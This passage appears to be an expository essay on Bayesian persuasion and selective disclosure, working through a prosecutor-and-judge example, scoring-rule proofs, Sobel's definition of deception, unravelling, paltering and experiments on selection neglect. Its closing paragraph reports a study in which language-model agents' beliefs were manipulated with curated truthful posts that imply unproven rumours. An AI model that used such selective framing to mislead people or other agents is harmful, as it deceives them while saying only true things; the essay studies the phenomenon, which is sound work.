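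With other payoffs, the best strategy can be very different. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the truly best policy and some extreme target. If the truly best policy gets more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything. If it gets less than half, the lobbyist does best to fund no study. The lobbyist has no reason to fund a slanted study in either case. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if slanted studies do benefit lobbyists in practice, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

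### Why the average loss cannot rise

The loss that someone with credences $q$ expects from stating them honestly is $G(q)=L(q,q)$. For the Brier loss with two states, $G(q)=q(1-q)$. Its graph is an arch, which is zero where the person is certain and peaks at 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. The proof has four steps.

1. Hold the stated credences $p$ fixed. The expected loss $\sum_s q(s)L(p,s)$ is then a straight-line function of $q$, because it only weights fixed losses by their probabilities.
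2. Under a proper loss nobody expects to do better than by stating $q$ itself. So $G(q)$ is the height of the lowest of these lines at $q$.
3. A curve that follows the lowest of a set of straight lines is concave. The average of $G$ at several points is therefore never more than $G$ at the average of the points.
4. The posteriors average to the prior, so

$$\sum_m P(m)\,G(p_m)\le G(\pi)$$

The left side is the listener's average loss after hearing the speaker, because a correct Bayesian's credences match how often the states occur after each message. The right side is the average loss of a listener who hears nothing. For the judge, the Brier loss falls from $0.3\times 0.7=0.21$ to $0.6\times 0.25+0.4\times 0=0.15$, and the log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.42.

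Updating also helps on average after each separate message. Suppose the judge hears "guilty" but keeps her credence at 0.3. Half the defendants she hears this about are guilty, and her loss is 0.49 for each of them and 0.09 for each innocent one. Her average loss is 0.29, compared with 0.25 if she moves to 0.5. The same holds for any message $m$ under any proper loss, because $p_m$ is the right credence after $m$ and she can't expect to do better by stating another.

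Both arguments assume that the listener has the right prior and the right idea of the speaker's policy. A speaker may be able to interfere with either. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) treats framing, such as an advertising slogan, as a shift in the listener's prior before any evidence arrives. If framing moved the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.5, her average loss would rise from 0.21 to 0.25 before she heard any report.

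### The cases inside the average

| Defendants, out of 100 | Judge's credence in guilt | Brier loss before | Brier loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty, reported guilty | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| 30 innocent, reported guilty | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | +0.16 |
| 40 innocent, reported innocent | 0.3 → 0 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| All 100 | | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

The investigation makes the judge's beliefs worse in 30 cases out of 100, and the prosecutor's extra convictions come from exactly those cases.

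Averaging over the innocent defendants alone gives a less comfortable result than averaging over everyone. The judge's Brier loss on these 70 people rises slightly, from 0.09 to 0.107. Her log loss on them falls, from 0.36 to 0.30. This is no accident of the numbers. Under the log loss, the average change in any one state $s$ is

$$-\sum_m \sigma(m\mid s)\ln\frac{\sigma(m\mid s)}{P(m)}$$

where $\sigma(m\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy sends $m$ in that state. This is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be positive. Under the log loss, then, a correct Bayesian listener gains on average in every state, while under the Brier loss she may gain only when we average across states.

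The investigation doesn't improve the judge's verdicts at all. She would get 70 cases right by acquitting everyone, and she still gets 70 right when the investigation leads her to convict 60 people, half of them wrongly. It replaces thirty mistaken acquittals with thirty mistaken convictions, and the judge in the example minds both errors equally. The no-harm result covers decisions as well as beliefs, since a payoff from acting optimally on one's credences is itself a proper score. But it guarantees only that the listener won't lose on average, and the prosecutor has arranged the investigation so that the judge gains nothing.

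Speaker-expected harm also depends on what the prosecutor knows when he reports. If he has only the test result, his own credence in guilt is 0.5, and he expects the report to reduce the judge's loss from 0.29 to 0.25, so by this measure he is helping her. Now suppose he knows who is guilty, and follows the same policy by tossing a weighted coin for each innocent defendant. When he says "guilty" of a defendant he knows is innocent, he expects to do harm of 0.16. The judge's beliefs and the frequencies are the same in both versions.

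### Harm compared with what?

The figure of −0.06 compares the judge's beliefs with her prior. If the investigation had revealed the truth, her loss would have been zero. The same policy therefore scores +0.15 against full disclosure, so whether the prosecutor counts as informing or harming the judge depends on the baseline.

Sobel's baseline, which lies between these two, is what the speaker could have said instead. He treats a message's accepted meaning as a claim that the state belongs to some set. The message is a lie if the true state is outside that set, and true but not the whole truth if the set contains the true state along with others.

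A message $m$ is deceptive if another message $n$ was available that would have left the truth with some credence, and the beliefs after $m$ are a mixture of the beliefs after $n$ and beliefs that rule out the truth altogether:

$$p_m=\lambda\,p_n+(1-\lambda)\,r,\qquad r(\text{truth})=0,\quad 0\le\lambda<1$$

With two states, this means that some other message would have given the truth more credence. With any number of states, the log loss is higher after $m$ than it would have been after $n$, because the credence in the truth shrinks by the factor $\lambda$. But the Brier loss can be lower, as when credences of (0.1, 0.9, 0) become (0.05, 0.45, 0.5) and the first state is true.

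Finally, a message is damaging if another available message would have led the listener to an action that is better for her in the actual state. Sobel then asks under which preferences deception must be damaging, which bears on the choice of loss function.

When the prosecutor knows the truth and chooses his own words, saying "guilty" of an innocent defendant is deceptive, because "innocent" would have left the judge certain of the truth. It is also damaging, because she would then have acquitted. Whether the message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning. "The defendant did it" is a lie, but "a witness places the defendant near the scene" may be true. One of Sobel's examples has this structure. The speaker always sends one message in one state, and in the other state sometimes sends the same message and sometimes a different one. Sobel counts the shared message as deceptive even though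 the listener knows the policy and reasons correctly.

The definition fits less well when the prosecutor has committed to reporting whatever the test shows, because he then has no other message to send. He could have chosen a different investigation, so we need to compare the policy, rather than the message, with its alternatives.

For the prosecutor who chooses his words, the baselines give these results with the Brier loss:

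| Baseline | An innocent defendant reported guilty | Average over the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Silence, if the judge takes it as no news | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Silence, if she takes it as proof of innocence | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Best available message | +0.25 | +0.075 |
| Full disclosure | +0.25 | +0.15 |

The last two rows differ because of the guilty defendants. Full disclosure would have made the judge certain of their guilt, but she assigns it a probability of only 0.5. Given how she now interprets the word "guilty", the prosecutor has no better message to send about them. Comparing his message with the best available one therefore counts only the harm done when he calls innocent people guilty. It leaves out how this habit makes the judge believe him less when he is telling the truth.

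If harm is measured against the listener's prior, a speaker who leaves that belief unchanged does no harm. This works well for legitimate secrets. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a doctor's patient has cancer, and asks the doctor. If the doctor answers every such question with "I can't discuss patients", the neighbour's credence stays at 10 percent and the harm is zero, whether or not the patient is ill. (A doctor who refuses to answer only when the news is bad gives the secret away.) But the harm is also zero when a seller watches a buyer sign for a wet house with a credence of 0.6 that it is dry, and keeps quiet in a way that reveals nothing.

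The expected surprise criterion also starts from what the listener already believed. It comes from *What counts as a lie?*, a forum post meant to cover misleading claims that are technically true.

Sobel objects to measuring harm from the prior for another reason. A buyer might be so suspicious that anything the seller does, even saying nothing, lowers the buyer's credence in a dry basement from 0.6 to 0.2. If the basement is dry, everything the seller can do causes a harm of 0.48. Calling the seller deceptive would be odd, since nothing the seller says makes a difference. The harm is zero if it is measured against the best available message instead. Sobel proves that a speaker with finitely many messages can always avoid deception in his sense, and he regards this as essential to any sensible definition.

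Silence is a natural baseline if the question is whether the speaker should have spoken. By construction, a speaker who says nothing does no harm relative to this baseline. The score also depends heavily on how the listener interprets silence. In the table, a judge who takes silence as proof of innocence would be wrong about every guilty defendant, so the prosecutor gets credit for preventing a mistake that his own silence would have caused.

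Sobel judges a message against the best one available to the speaker, so a partial disclosure that improves on the listener's prior beliefs can still count as deceptive if the speaker could have said more. He accepts this, and he also accepts that a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis deceives the patient, though perhaps for the patient's good. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deceptive practices, an omission can also be deceptive. As Sobel describes them, the guidelines also require that the practice mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and materially affect that consumer, which brings them closer to his notion of damage.

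To allow for confidentiality, an evaluator would have to exclude messages that the speaker has no right to send. The doctor talking to the neighbour then counts as doing no harm, because naming the illness is no longer an option. This makes a moral judgement part of the measurement, but others can see that judgement and dispute it.

**Full disclosure** is the most demanding baseline and in some ways the simplest, since a fully informed listener has a loss of zero. Under this baseline, every secret counts as harm. If the patient in the example does have cancer, the doctor's refusal to discuss it scores +0.81.

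It also ignores the listener's limited attention. Suppose a seller hands over a 200-page survey that mentions the winter flooding on page 140, and the buyer has a one in ten chance of reaching that page and otherwise stays at 0.6. The seller has disclosed everything, but the buyer's expected loss is 0.324, only slightly below the initial 0.36. A single sentence about the flooding would have brought it close to zero. If "full disclosure" means handing over all the documents, the seller isn't penalized for burying the fact. But no answer of reasonable length can meet the standard if it requires the listener to end up knowing everything. Comparing a message with the best one of similar length avoids both problems, although someone has to find that best message.

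### When the speaker cannot commit

The prosecutor's scheme works because the law makes him report every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also point to clinical trials, which researchers must register in advance if they want a major medical journal to consider the results.

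If the prosecutor instead knows the truth and can say whatever he likes, he will prefer to say "guilty" even when the policy tells him to say "innocent". A judge who expects this ignores him and acquits everyone. A judge who still trusts the old policy assigns every defendant a 0.5 probability of guilt and convicts them all, and her average loss rises from 0.21 to 0.25. She is harmed on average, but she is no longer a correct Bayesian listener, because she is wrong about the policy. The no-harm result therefore requires the listener to be right about what the speaker does, even if the speaker hasn't committed to a policy.

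Commitment does affect how much a correct listener learns, and not always in the expected direction. Eilat and Neeman's (2023) *Communication with endogenous deception costs* studies a speaker who dislikes deceiving. Its example is like the prosecutor's, except that the prior is one third. A speaker who departs from the message the listener expects in the actual state loses utility equal to the resulting shift in the listener's belief.

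| Cost of deceiving | How often the speaker gets the desired action | Listener's average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.22 |
| Equal to the shift in belief | 1/3 | 0 |
| Prohibitive, so the speaker can commit | 2/3 | 0.17 |

With the middle cost, the speaker can sustain a policy of telling the whole truth. Falsely claiming the favourable state would gain 1, but it would also cost 1 because it would move the listener's belief from 0 to 1. The speaker can no longer sustain the policy that is best under commitment. Under that policy, the favourable message moves the listener's belief only to 0.5, so sending it when the policy doesn't call for it would gain 1 and cost only 0.5. The listener therefore does best with a speaker who has some scruples about deceiving, and worse with one who can commit to any policy.

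A speaker can be informative even if it has no scruples and can't commit in advance to what it will say. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if the lawmaker passes the first, and 0 if neither passes. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be good.

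If the lawmaker believed everything, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. For its advice to be credible, every message it uses must be worth the same to it. It can do this by making its favourite message less informative. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. That recommendation raises the lawmaker's belief that the reform is good only to 75 percent, where he is indifferent, and he then passes it half the time. Each recommendation is now worth 1 to the think tank. The lawmaker's average Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

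With commitment, the think tank would choose the same policy, but the lawmaker would pass the second reform every time the think tank recommended it, raising the think tank's average payoff from 1 to 5/3. The lawmaker's beliefs would be the same in both cases, so any belief score would be the same too. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, apart from special cases, commitment benefits any speaker who, like the think tank, gains from randomising without it.

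Speakers who can hide evidence but not forge it may not need commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), a speaker runs tests in private and shows only the results she likes. The listener doesn't know how many tests she could run. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the customer buys if he is at least 75 percent confident that it is good. Suppose there is a one in two chance that the speaker can run only one test, a one in four chance that she can run two, and so on. She picks a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20 percent of the time, runs it as often as she can, and shows one pass if she gets any.

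Taken at face value, a pass would imply a credence of 83 percent. But with hidden repetitions, a bad product has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, so a customer who allows for them arrives at a credence of exactly 75 percent. This is the same spread of posteriors that the speaker would have chosen with full commitment, but she had to use a stricter test to achieve it because the customer discounts her evidence.

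Arieli and Stewart find that this works quite generally, provided that the speaker can always run at least one test and the listener has a response bad enough for the speaker to deter her from deviating. But *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses a stricter notion of equilibrium and finds that the speaker can fall short of the commitment payoff if her ideal policy sometimes leaves the listener with a belief that she would want to improve by disclosing more. The prosecutor's policy doesn't have this problem, because one message leaves the judge certain and the other already gets the prosecutor his conviction.

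Outside checks can also substitute for commitment. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the listener can observe how often the speaker sends each message but not whether the speaker follows the stated policy. A prosecutor whose totals are public can depart from his policy undetected only by swapping one defendant's report for another's. Since every conviction is worth the same to him, he gains nothing by swapping and has no reason to abandon his stated policy.

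In Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the speaker commissions a study but has some chance of tampering with the report. A chance of up to 3/7 doesn't change the prosecutor's conviction rate, because he can compensate by making the study more honest. Just above 3/7, even a perfectly honest study can't make "guilty" credible enough, and his conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues also show that in some settings the listener benefits when tampering becomes more likely.

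### Has the prosecutor deceived the judge?

On one view, a speaker does not deceive a listener who knows what he is doing and allows for it. Eilat and Neeman argue that we can judge deception only against what the listener expects. In their model, a speaker deceives by departing from the expected policy, so deception never occurs in equilibrium. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) likewise describes strategic disclosure by language models as influence "without resorting to deception".

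A good deal supports this view. When the judge's credence is 0.5, half the defendants are guilty, so she is perfectly calibrated. She understands what the prosecutor means by "guilty" and would have no reason to refuse his reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms real listeners, limited rationality may be the reason. The problem would then lie with the listener rather than with selective reporting itself.

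But the same argument would clear the manager quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, who asks whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it. A commenter there offers a counterexample. Suppose 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. You correctly raise your credence that the stranger is good from 49 to 96 percent. If the stranger is one of the liars, your Brier loss has gone from 0.24 to 0.92, and you believe what the liar wanted you to believe. Your average loss over all strangers falls by 0.23, but that improvement comes from the people who told you the truth, so it seems perverse to give the liars any credit for it.

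Sobel makes a similar argument. A rational listener can know that some messages will mislead her and have no way to avoid it except to stop listening, which would usually leave her worse off. For example, poker players know that their opponents bluff but still sometimes fold to bluffs.

The average can also hide very large errors. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) studies a listener who knows that someone is influencing which evidence he remembers, and who corrects for it. Suppose he has a single memory, which points to the true one of two equally likely states 80 percent of the time, and which he normally recalls half the time. A manipulator who favours state 1 raises the chance of recall to 90 percent if the memory supports that state, and cuts it to 10 percent if it doesn't. When the listener remembers nothing, he now suspects that his memory supported the other state, and his credence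 in state 1 drops to 0.26. His average credence in state 1 is still 0.5. But his average Brier loss falls from 0.205 to 0.176, so by this measure the manipulation helps him, because remembering nothing is now evidence about the state.

Leung then considers listeners who have many memories but don't know how many. Their correction for forgotten evidence stays limited, while the evidence they recall keeps accumulating. If the manipulation is strong enough, a listener with an unusually large memory becomes almost certain of the wrong state, though the average posterior across all listeners still doesn't change.

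If we say that a listener who knows the policy can't be deceived, we need a separate word for what happens in the 30 cases where the judge convicts an innocent person. If we want the score to reflect those cases, we can't use a correct Bayesian as the reference listener, take her prior as the baseline and average over the whole policy all at once. The proof above shows that this combination gives every possible speaker a harm of zero or less, so the most manipulative speaker could never score worse than one who says nothing.

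## When does a true but selective report make beliefs worse?

A speaker who says only true things can raise a listener's average loss if the listener doesn't know how the speaker chose what to say, or doesn't think about it. The no-harm proof covers listeners who know the speaker's policy and allow for it. How much the speaker can raise the loss depends on what the listener infers from silence.

### When silence gives the answer away

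Suppose a surveyor grades every house from 1 (floods each winter) to 5 (always dry) and gives the seller a certificate showing the grade. The five grades are equally common. A seller can show the buyer the certificate or withhold it, but can't alter it. The buyer knows that every seller has one.

If all sellers kept quiet, the buyer would estimate a grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their certificates. Once they do, the buyer knows that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3. These grades average 2, so sellers with a 3 show their certificates as well. The average among silent sellers then falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also show theirs. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by doing so, and the buyer can be certain of their grade from their silence.

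Economists call this unravelling and usually credit it to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Selective disclosure does no damage here, because a buyer who reasons this way ends up knowing every grade. But this works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists and that the seller would show a good one.

In 1985 Ronald Dye relaxed the first of these conditions. Suppose only half the sellers ever had a survey, and the others can't prove that they didn't. Out of 100 sellers, the 50 without a certificate keep quiet because they have no choice. If the 20 with a 1 or a 2 hide among them, the buyer's estimate after silence is

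$$\frac{50\times 3+10\times 1+10\times 2}{70}=2.57$$

A seller with a 2 is better off silent and a seller with a 3 is better off speaking, so neither has a reason to change. Sellers hide less bad news when they are more likely to have evidence. If 90 sellers in 100 had certificates, only those with a 1 would hide them, and buyers would infer an average grade of 1.71 from silence.

Some of the buyer's estimates still get worse, including some where the seller is honest. We can measure this with squared error, the counterpart of the Brier loss for a quantity. When a seller hides a grade of 1, the buyer's estimate moves from 3 to 2.57 and the squared error falls from 4 to 2.47. When the seller of a grade 5 house is silent because they have no certificate, the estimate moves the same way but the error rises from 4 to 5.90. Measured from the prior, the concealer has helped the buyer and the honest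 seller has harmed them. Sobel's baseline corrects this by comparing each seller's message with the best one available to them, since only the concealer could have sent a better one.

### When there may be more evidence in the drawer

Drug companies can run extra trials as well as hide existing ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites a finding that, of 4,209 trials legally required to report results in the United States, about 41 percent did so within the one-year deadline. It also mentions that Merck delayed releasing data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

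In the paper's model, a speaker runs one public experiment and may then run others in private, showing only the favorable results. Suppose the speaker is a drug company and the listener is a doctor. The doctor won't prescribe the drug if its chance of being good is below 1/3, prescribes it cautiously from 1/3 to 2/3, and prescribes it freely above 2/3. The company gains 0 from no prescription, 2 from cautious prescribing and 3 from free prescribing. If the doctor's prior that the drug is good is 1/4, the company's ideal public trial leaves the doctor either certain that the drug is bad or believing it has exactly a 1/3 chance of being good.

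At 1/3, though, the company would like to run a decisive trial in secret and publish it only if the drug turns out to be good. If the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the company could do this, hearing nothing more should lower the credence from 1/3 to 1/5:

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac23}=\frac15$$

The doctor then doesn't prescribe, which also hurts a company that ran no secret trial. The speaker falls short of the commitment payoff here when the listener is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the speaker can run. If the listener knows the number, the speaker can avoid this loss by running that many worthless experiments and publishing them all, which proves that nothing is missing. A naive doctor stays at 1/3 and never penalises the company for what it might be hiding.

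In Dye's setting, a speaker who is more likely to have evidence discloses more of it. Passing evidence along a chain can reverse this result. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models parents who want their children to believe that hard work pays. Each parent has one true anecdote of their own and usually some inherited ones, and chooses which to pass on. Sometimes communication fails and the child inherits nothing. As communication becomes more reliable, parents disclose less, until they pass on only the most favourable kind of anecdote.

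This is because a child who hears three success stories knows that unflattering ones probably came before, between and after them. A fourth story is good news in itself, but it also reveals one more gap in which failures could have gone missing. When messages rarely get lost, these gaps are long, so a story has to be very favourable to be worth telling. The result covers equilibria in which swapping a weaker story for a stronger one always raises the child's belief, or in which parents disclose exactly those stories that exceed some threshold of strength. Children who understand this discount what they hear, while a naive child concludes that hard work almost always succeeds.

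### Ten trials, with only the successes reported

To see how much selective reporting can mislead a naive listener, suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug. Each trial independently comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the drug works and 0.4 if it doesn't, and the prior probability that it works is 1/2. The company reports all the positive trials and none of the others.

A positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a negative one divides them by 1.5. A naive listener who hears about $k$ positives counts only those. A correct listener knows there were ten trials and counts the unreported ones as negative.

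$$\text{naive odds}=1.5^{\,k},\qquad \text{correct odds}=1.5^{\,k-(10-k)}=1.5^{\,2k-10}$$

After four true positive reports, a naive listener is fairly confident that the drug works, with odds of 5.06 to 1 (a credence of 0.835). The correct odds are 0.44 to 1 (a credence of 0.308), so a listener who reasons correctly from the same reports is fairly confident that it doesn't.

| Positives | How often | Naive credence | Correct credence | Frequency × squared gap |
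|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.600 | 0.038 | 0.0066 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.692 | 0.081 | 0.0246 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.771 | 0.165 | 0.0473 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.835 | 0.308 | 0.0504 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.884 | 0.500 | 0.0295 |
| 6 | 0.181 | 0.919 | 0.692 | 0.0093 |
| 7 | 0.129 | 0.945 | 0.835 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.962 | 0.919 | 0.0001 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.0000 |
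| 10 | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0 |

The naive listener's probability that the drug works never drops below 0.5, because nothing the company reports can lower it. If the drug works, the listener's average Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.012. If it doesn't, the loss rises to 0.677. The average over both cases is 0.344, which is worse than the 0.25 from hearing nothing. The correct listener's average loss falls to 0.174.

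The split between calibration and refinement shows where the damage comes from. Every number of positives produces a different naive credence, so grouping cases by what the naive listener believes is the same as grouping them by the number of positives. The naive listener's credences therefore separate good drugs from bad ones exactly as well as the correct listener's do. Both gain 0.25 − 0.174 = 0.076 in refinement. But the naive credences are far too high, and the last column of the table adds up to a calibration loss of 0.170:

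$$0.344=0.25-0.076+0.170$$

So the naive listener has received all the information in the ten trials and needs only the number of trials to use it perfectly. A public trial register supplies this number even when the company withholds the results.

### Misleading and withholding

This suggests a tidy proposal. Lost calibration would mark a report as misleading, while refinement that full disclosure would have provided, and the report didn't, would mark it as withholding. Applying this to four policies for reporting the same trials gives, for a naive listener:

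| What the company shows | Calibration lost | Refinement not gained | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 0 | 0 | 0.174 |
| Every positive | 0.170 | 0 | 0.344 |
| Positives, but never more than three | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.311 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.076 | 0.250 |

The proposal gives the right results in the first and last rows. The second row is stranger, because the company suppresses half its results on average, yet under the proposal this counts as no withholding. That is defensible if "withholding" means keeping information from the listener, since the listener can infer the number of negatives from the number of positives. In the third row, the company says less and does less harm, because the naive listener accumulates fewer one-sided results.

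A more serious problem for the proposal is that opposite errors can cancel out when calibration is measured. Suppose a company overstates how well its own drugs work and understates how well its rivals' do, and a listener ends up giving both kinds a 0.7 chance of working. In fact, 50 percent of the company's drugs work and 90 percent of the rivals' do. If the two kinds are equally common, 70 percent of all the drugs work, which matches the listener's estimate, so calibration looks perfect. The error of 0.2 in each direction adds 0.04 to the average loss, but this is counted as missing refinement, so both misleading campaigns are scored as withholding. An evaluator could avoid this by checking calibration separately for each kind of drug, but that takes many more cases.

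A listener who has learned to discount a liar causes a similar problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is perfectly calibrated and lacks only refinement, so the proposal would say the prosecutor merely withheld information, even if he knew the defendant was innocent and said "guilty" anyway. Conversely, if a listener misreads complete evidence, the listener's calibration suffers even though the speaker has misled nobody.

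Separating lost calibration from missing refinement is more useful for choosing remedies than for assigning blame. Telling listeners how a speaker selects the evidence can restore calibration, but only more evidence can supply the missing refinement. Neither term is defined for a single conversation, so an evaluator needs many comparable cases to compute them.

### Do people allow for what they aren't shown?

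Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with people in a simple game where speakers could disclose or withhold private information. Speakers disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Listeners should have read silence as bad news, but without repeated feedback many weren't suspicious enough. The speakers' stated beliefs about how listeners would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld followed those beliefs closely, so their silence was a reasonable response to the mistake they expected listeners to make.

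Listeners' uncertainty about the speakers' strategy could explain this. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed that uncertainty by replacing the speaker with a computer and explaining its rule. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

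Anyone who has guessed "above" can work out that each missing number is 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. A control group saw the same numbers as the other group, plus a 70 (or a 130, after a guess of "below") in place of each missing one, so both groups had the same information.

In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two numbers were missing. The visible numbers averaged 130, but the correct estimate was 110, which was also the true average. The mean estimate was 109.8 in the control group and 119.4 in the group that had to think about the missing numbers. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers, the second group's estimates were 0.4 to 0.6 closer to 1 than the control group's across all rounds.

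Enke paid participants by a quadratic scoring rule with a floor of zero, so their earnings are close to a direct measure of belief harm. Expected pay for the estimates was €10.32 in the control group and €6.33 in the other group. Participants in the lower-earning group had been told nothing false, and they knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them.

The 0.4 to 0.6 is an average over people who mostly weren't near the middle. About 60 percent of participants fitted best as either fully correct or fully naive, as did 87 percent of those who followed a stable rule. An evaluator who scores deception on one "typical" listener could therefore get the sign of the effect wrong. In the ten-trial example, a listener whose credences lie halfway between the naive and the correct ones has an average Brier loss of 0.217, so the company's reports help. A population that is half naive and half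 correct has an average loss of 0.259, so the same reports do harm. They start to do harm once about 45 percent of listeners are naive.

Enke also looked into why people make the mistake. In one version, the computer chose at random which numbers to leave out, so nobody had to correct for selection, yet many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. People neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were more awkward to average, even where working out a missing number was no harder. An on-screen reminder about the numbers they didn't see cut this neglect by about half. It seems that many people never think of the missing evidence, which is more hopeful than if they were unable to correct for it. But feedback on six earlier estimates made no difference. Jin and colleagues' finding suggests that repeated feedback can help, so the kind or amount of feedback may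 matter.

A naive listener can still be misled after hearing from both sides. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, imagine findings that equal 9 one time in five and 4 otherwise, so the true mean is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and presents the 9s, while the other presents the 4s. If a panel displays equal numbers of each, a listener who averages them will estimate 6.5, because the display doesn't show how rare the 9s are.

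The proposed remedy is to give both advocates the same number of slots, assign each slot to a particular study in advance, and leave it empty if the advocate withholds that study. With many studies, the first advocate fills a fifth of the slots and the second fills four fifths. The listener then sees 20 percent nines and 80 percent fours, which average 5. If the advocates can use the slots of withheld studies for studies they favour, the estimate returns to 6.5.

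Sometimes a report is selective because of how its data are collected, not because the speaker chose what to include. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models an online marketplace whose honesty score for a seller counts every honest admission of a fault but only those lies that buyers detect. If the seller lies about half the faulty phones and buyers detect one lie in five, the score under the model's equations is about 83 percent, although the true honesty rate is 50 percent and every entry in the record is true. The seller profits from managing such a score only if buyers take it at face value rather than correcting for undetected lies.

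### True words against false ones

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, break a lie into an intent to deceive, a literal falsehood and a false impression in the listener. A palter lacks only the literal falsehood. One of them makes furniture as a hobby, and when a friend admires a shop-bought desk in his office, he can palter by saying "thank you", which lets the friend think he made it. The other plays tournament bridge, and can truthfully mention reaching the finals of a world championship without adding that a tenth of the pairs get that far or that he usually does worse. Like the drug company with its ten trials, he reports a true result and omits facts the listener needs to judge it.

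They conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies. Palters are harder to detect and easier to deny, so people punish them less and use them more. There are also many more ways to palter about a fact than to lie about it. They exclude cases where listeners already correct for the exaggeration, as with inflated letters of recommendation, because those listeners don't form a false impression.

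This is an argument from incentives, and Schauer and Zeckhauser offer no count of either lies or palters. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, measured two of the quantities it depends on, how often people choose each kind of message and how well each works, in three preregistered experiments with 3,615 participants. A wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments decided the state. The speaker always earned more if the listener chose red, and the listener earned more for choosing the right colour. Speakers who saw that the segment was blue could tell the truth or send one deceptive message, which differed between groups:

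- "The state is red", a direct lie
- "I don't know the colour of the state", feigned ignorance
- "The state was more likely to be red than blue", a partial truth
- silence

Three times in ten the wheel stopped on a segment whose colour the speaker couldn't see. In the groups with an evasive option, the computer then sent that group's evasive message automatically, which gave an excuse to speakers who chose the same message to deceive.

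Speakers were less willing to lie directly than to stay silent or tell a partial truth, even though, if anything, they expected the lie to work better. The gap narrowed when they knew that listeners would later find out about the deception, but they still deceived more often with a partial truth than with a direct lie. This suggests that palters appeal to speakers partly, but not only, because nobody can prove the deception. It also supports Schauer and Zeckhauser's claim about how common paltering is.

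The evidence on effectiveness points the other way. Listeners chose red most often after the direct lie, followed by the partial truth, with silence and feigned ignorance behind. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that listeners take messages at face value, since they thought speakers equally likely to deceive in every group. The comparison with the direct lie needs some care, however. If a share $d$ of the speakers who see blue choose to deceive, a correct Bayesian listener should believe

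$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{evasion})=\frac{0.25}{0.3+0.4d},\qquad P(\text{red}\mid\text{“red”})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.4d}$$

When half of them deceive, these are 0.5 and 0.6, so even a careful listener would trust the direct claim more. Comparing the evasions gives cleaner evidence of naivety, because all three have the same formula. The partial truth also persuaded listeners even though they already knew how many segments were red.

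A palter may thus do less damage than a lie each time it is used, but more damage in total. Alempaki and colleagues combined the choices of speakers and listeners and found that every kind of evasion could cost both sides money, sometimes more than direct lies did.

### True fragments and language models

Language models that read and summarise news feeds are listeners too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models feeds of truthful posts selected and arranged to suggest a rumour that no single post established. The 1,090 rumours came from six news events. Each model first reported what it took from the feed and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

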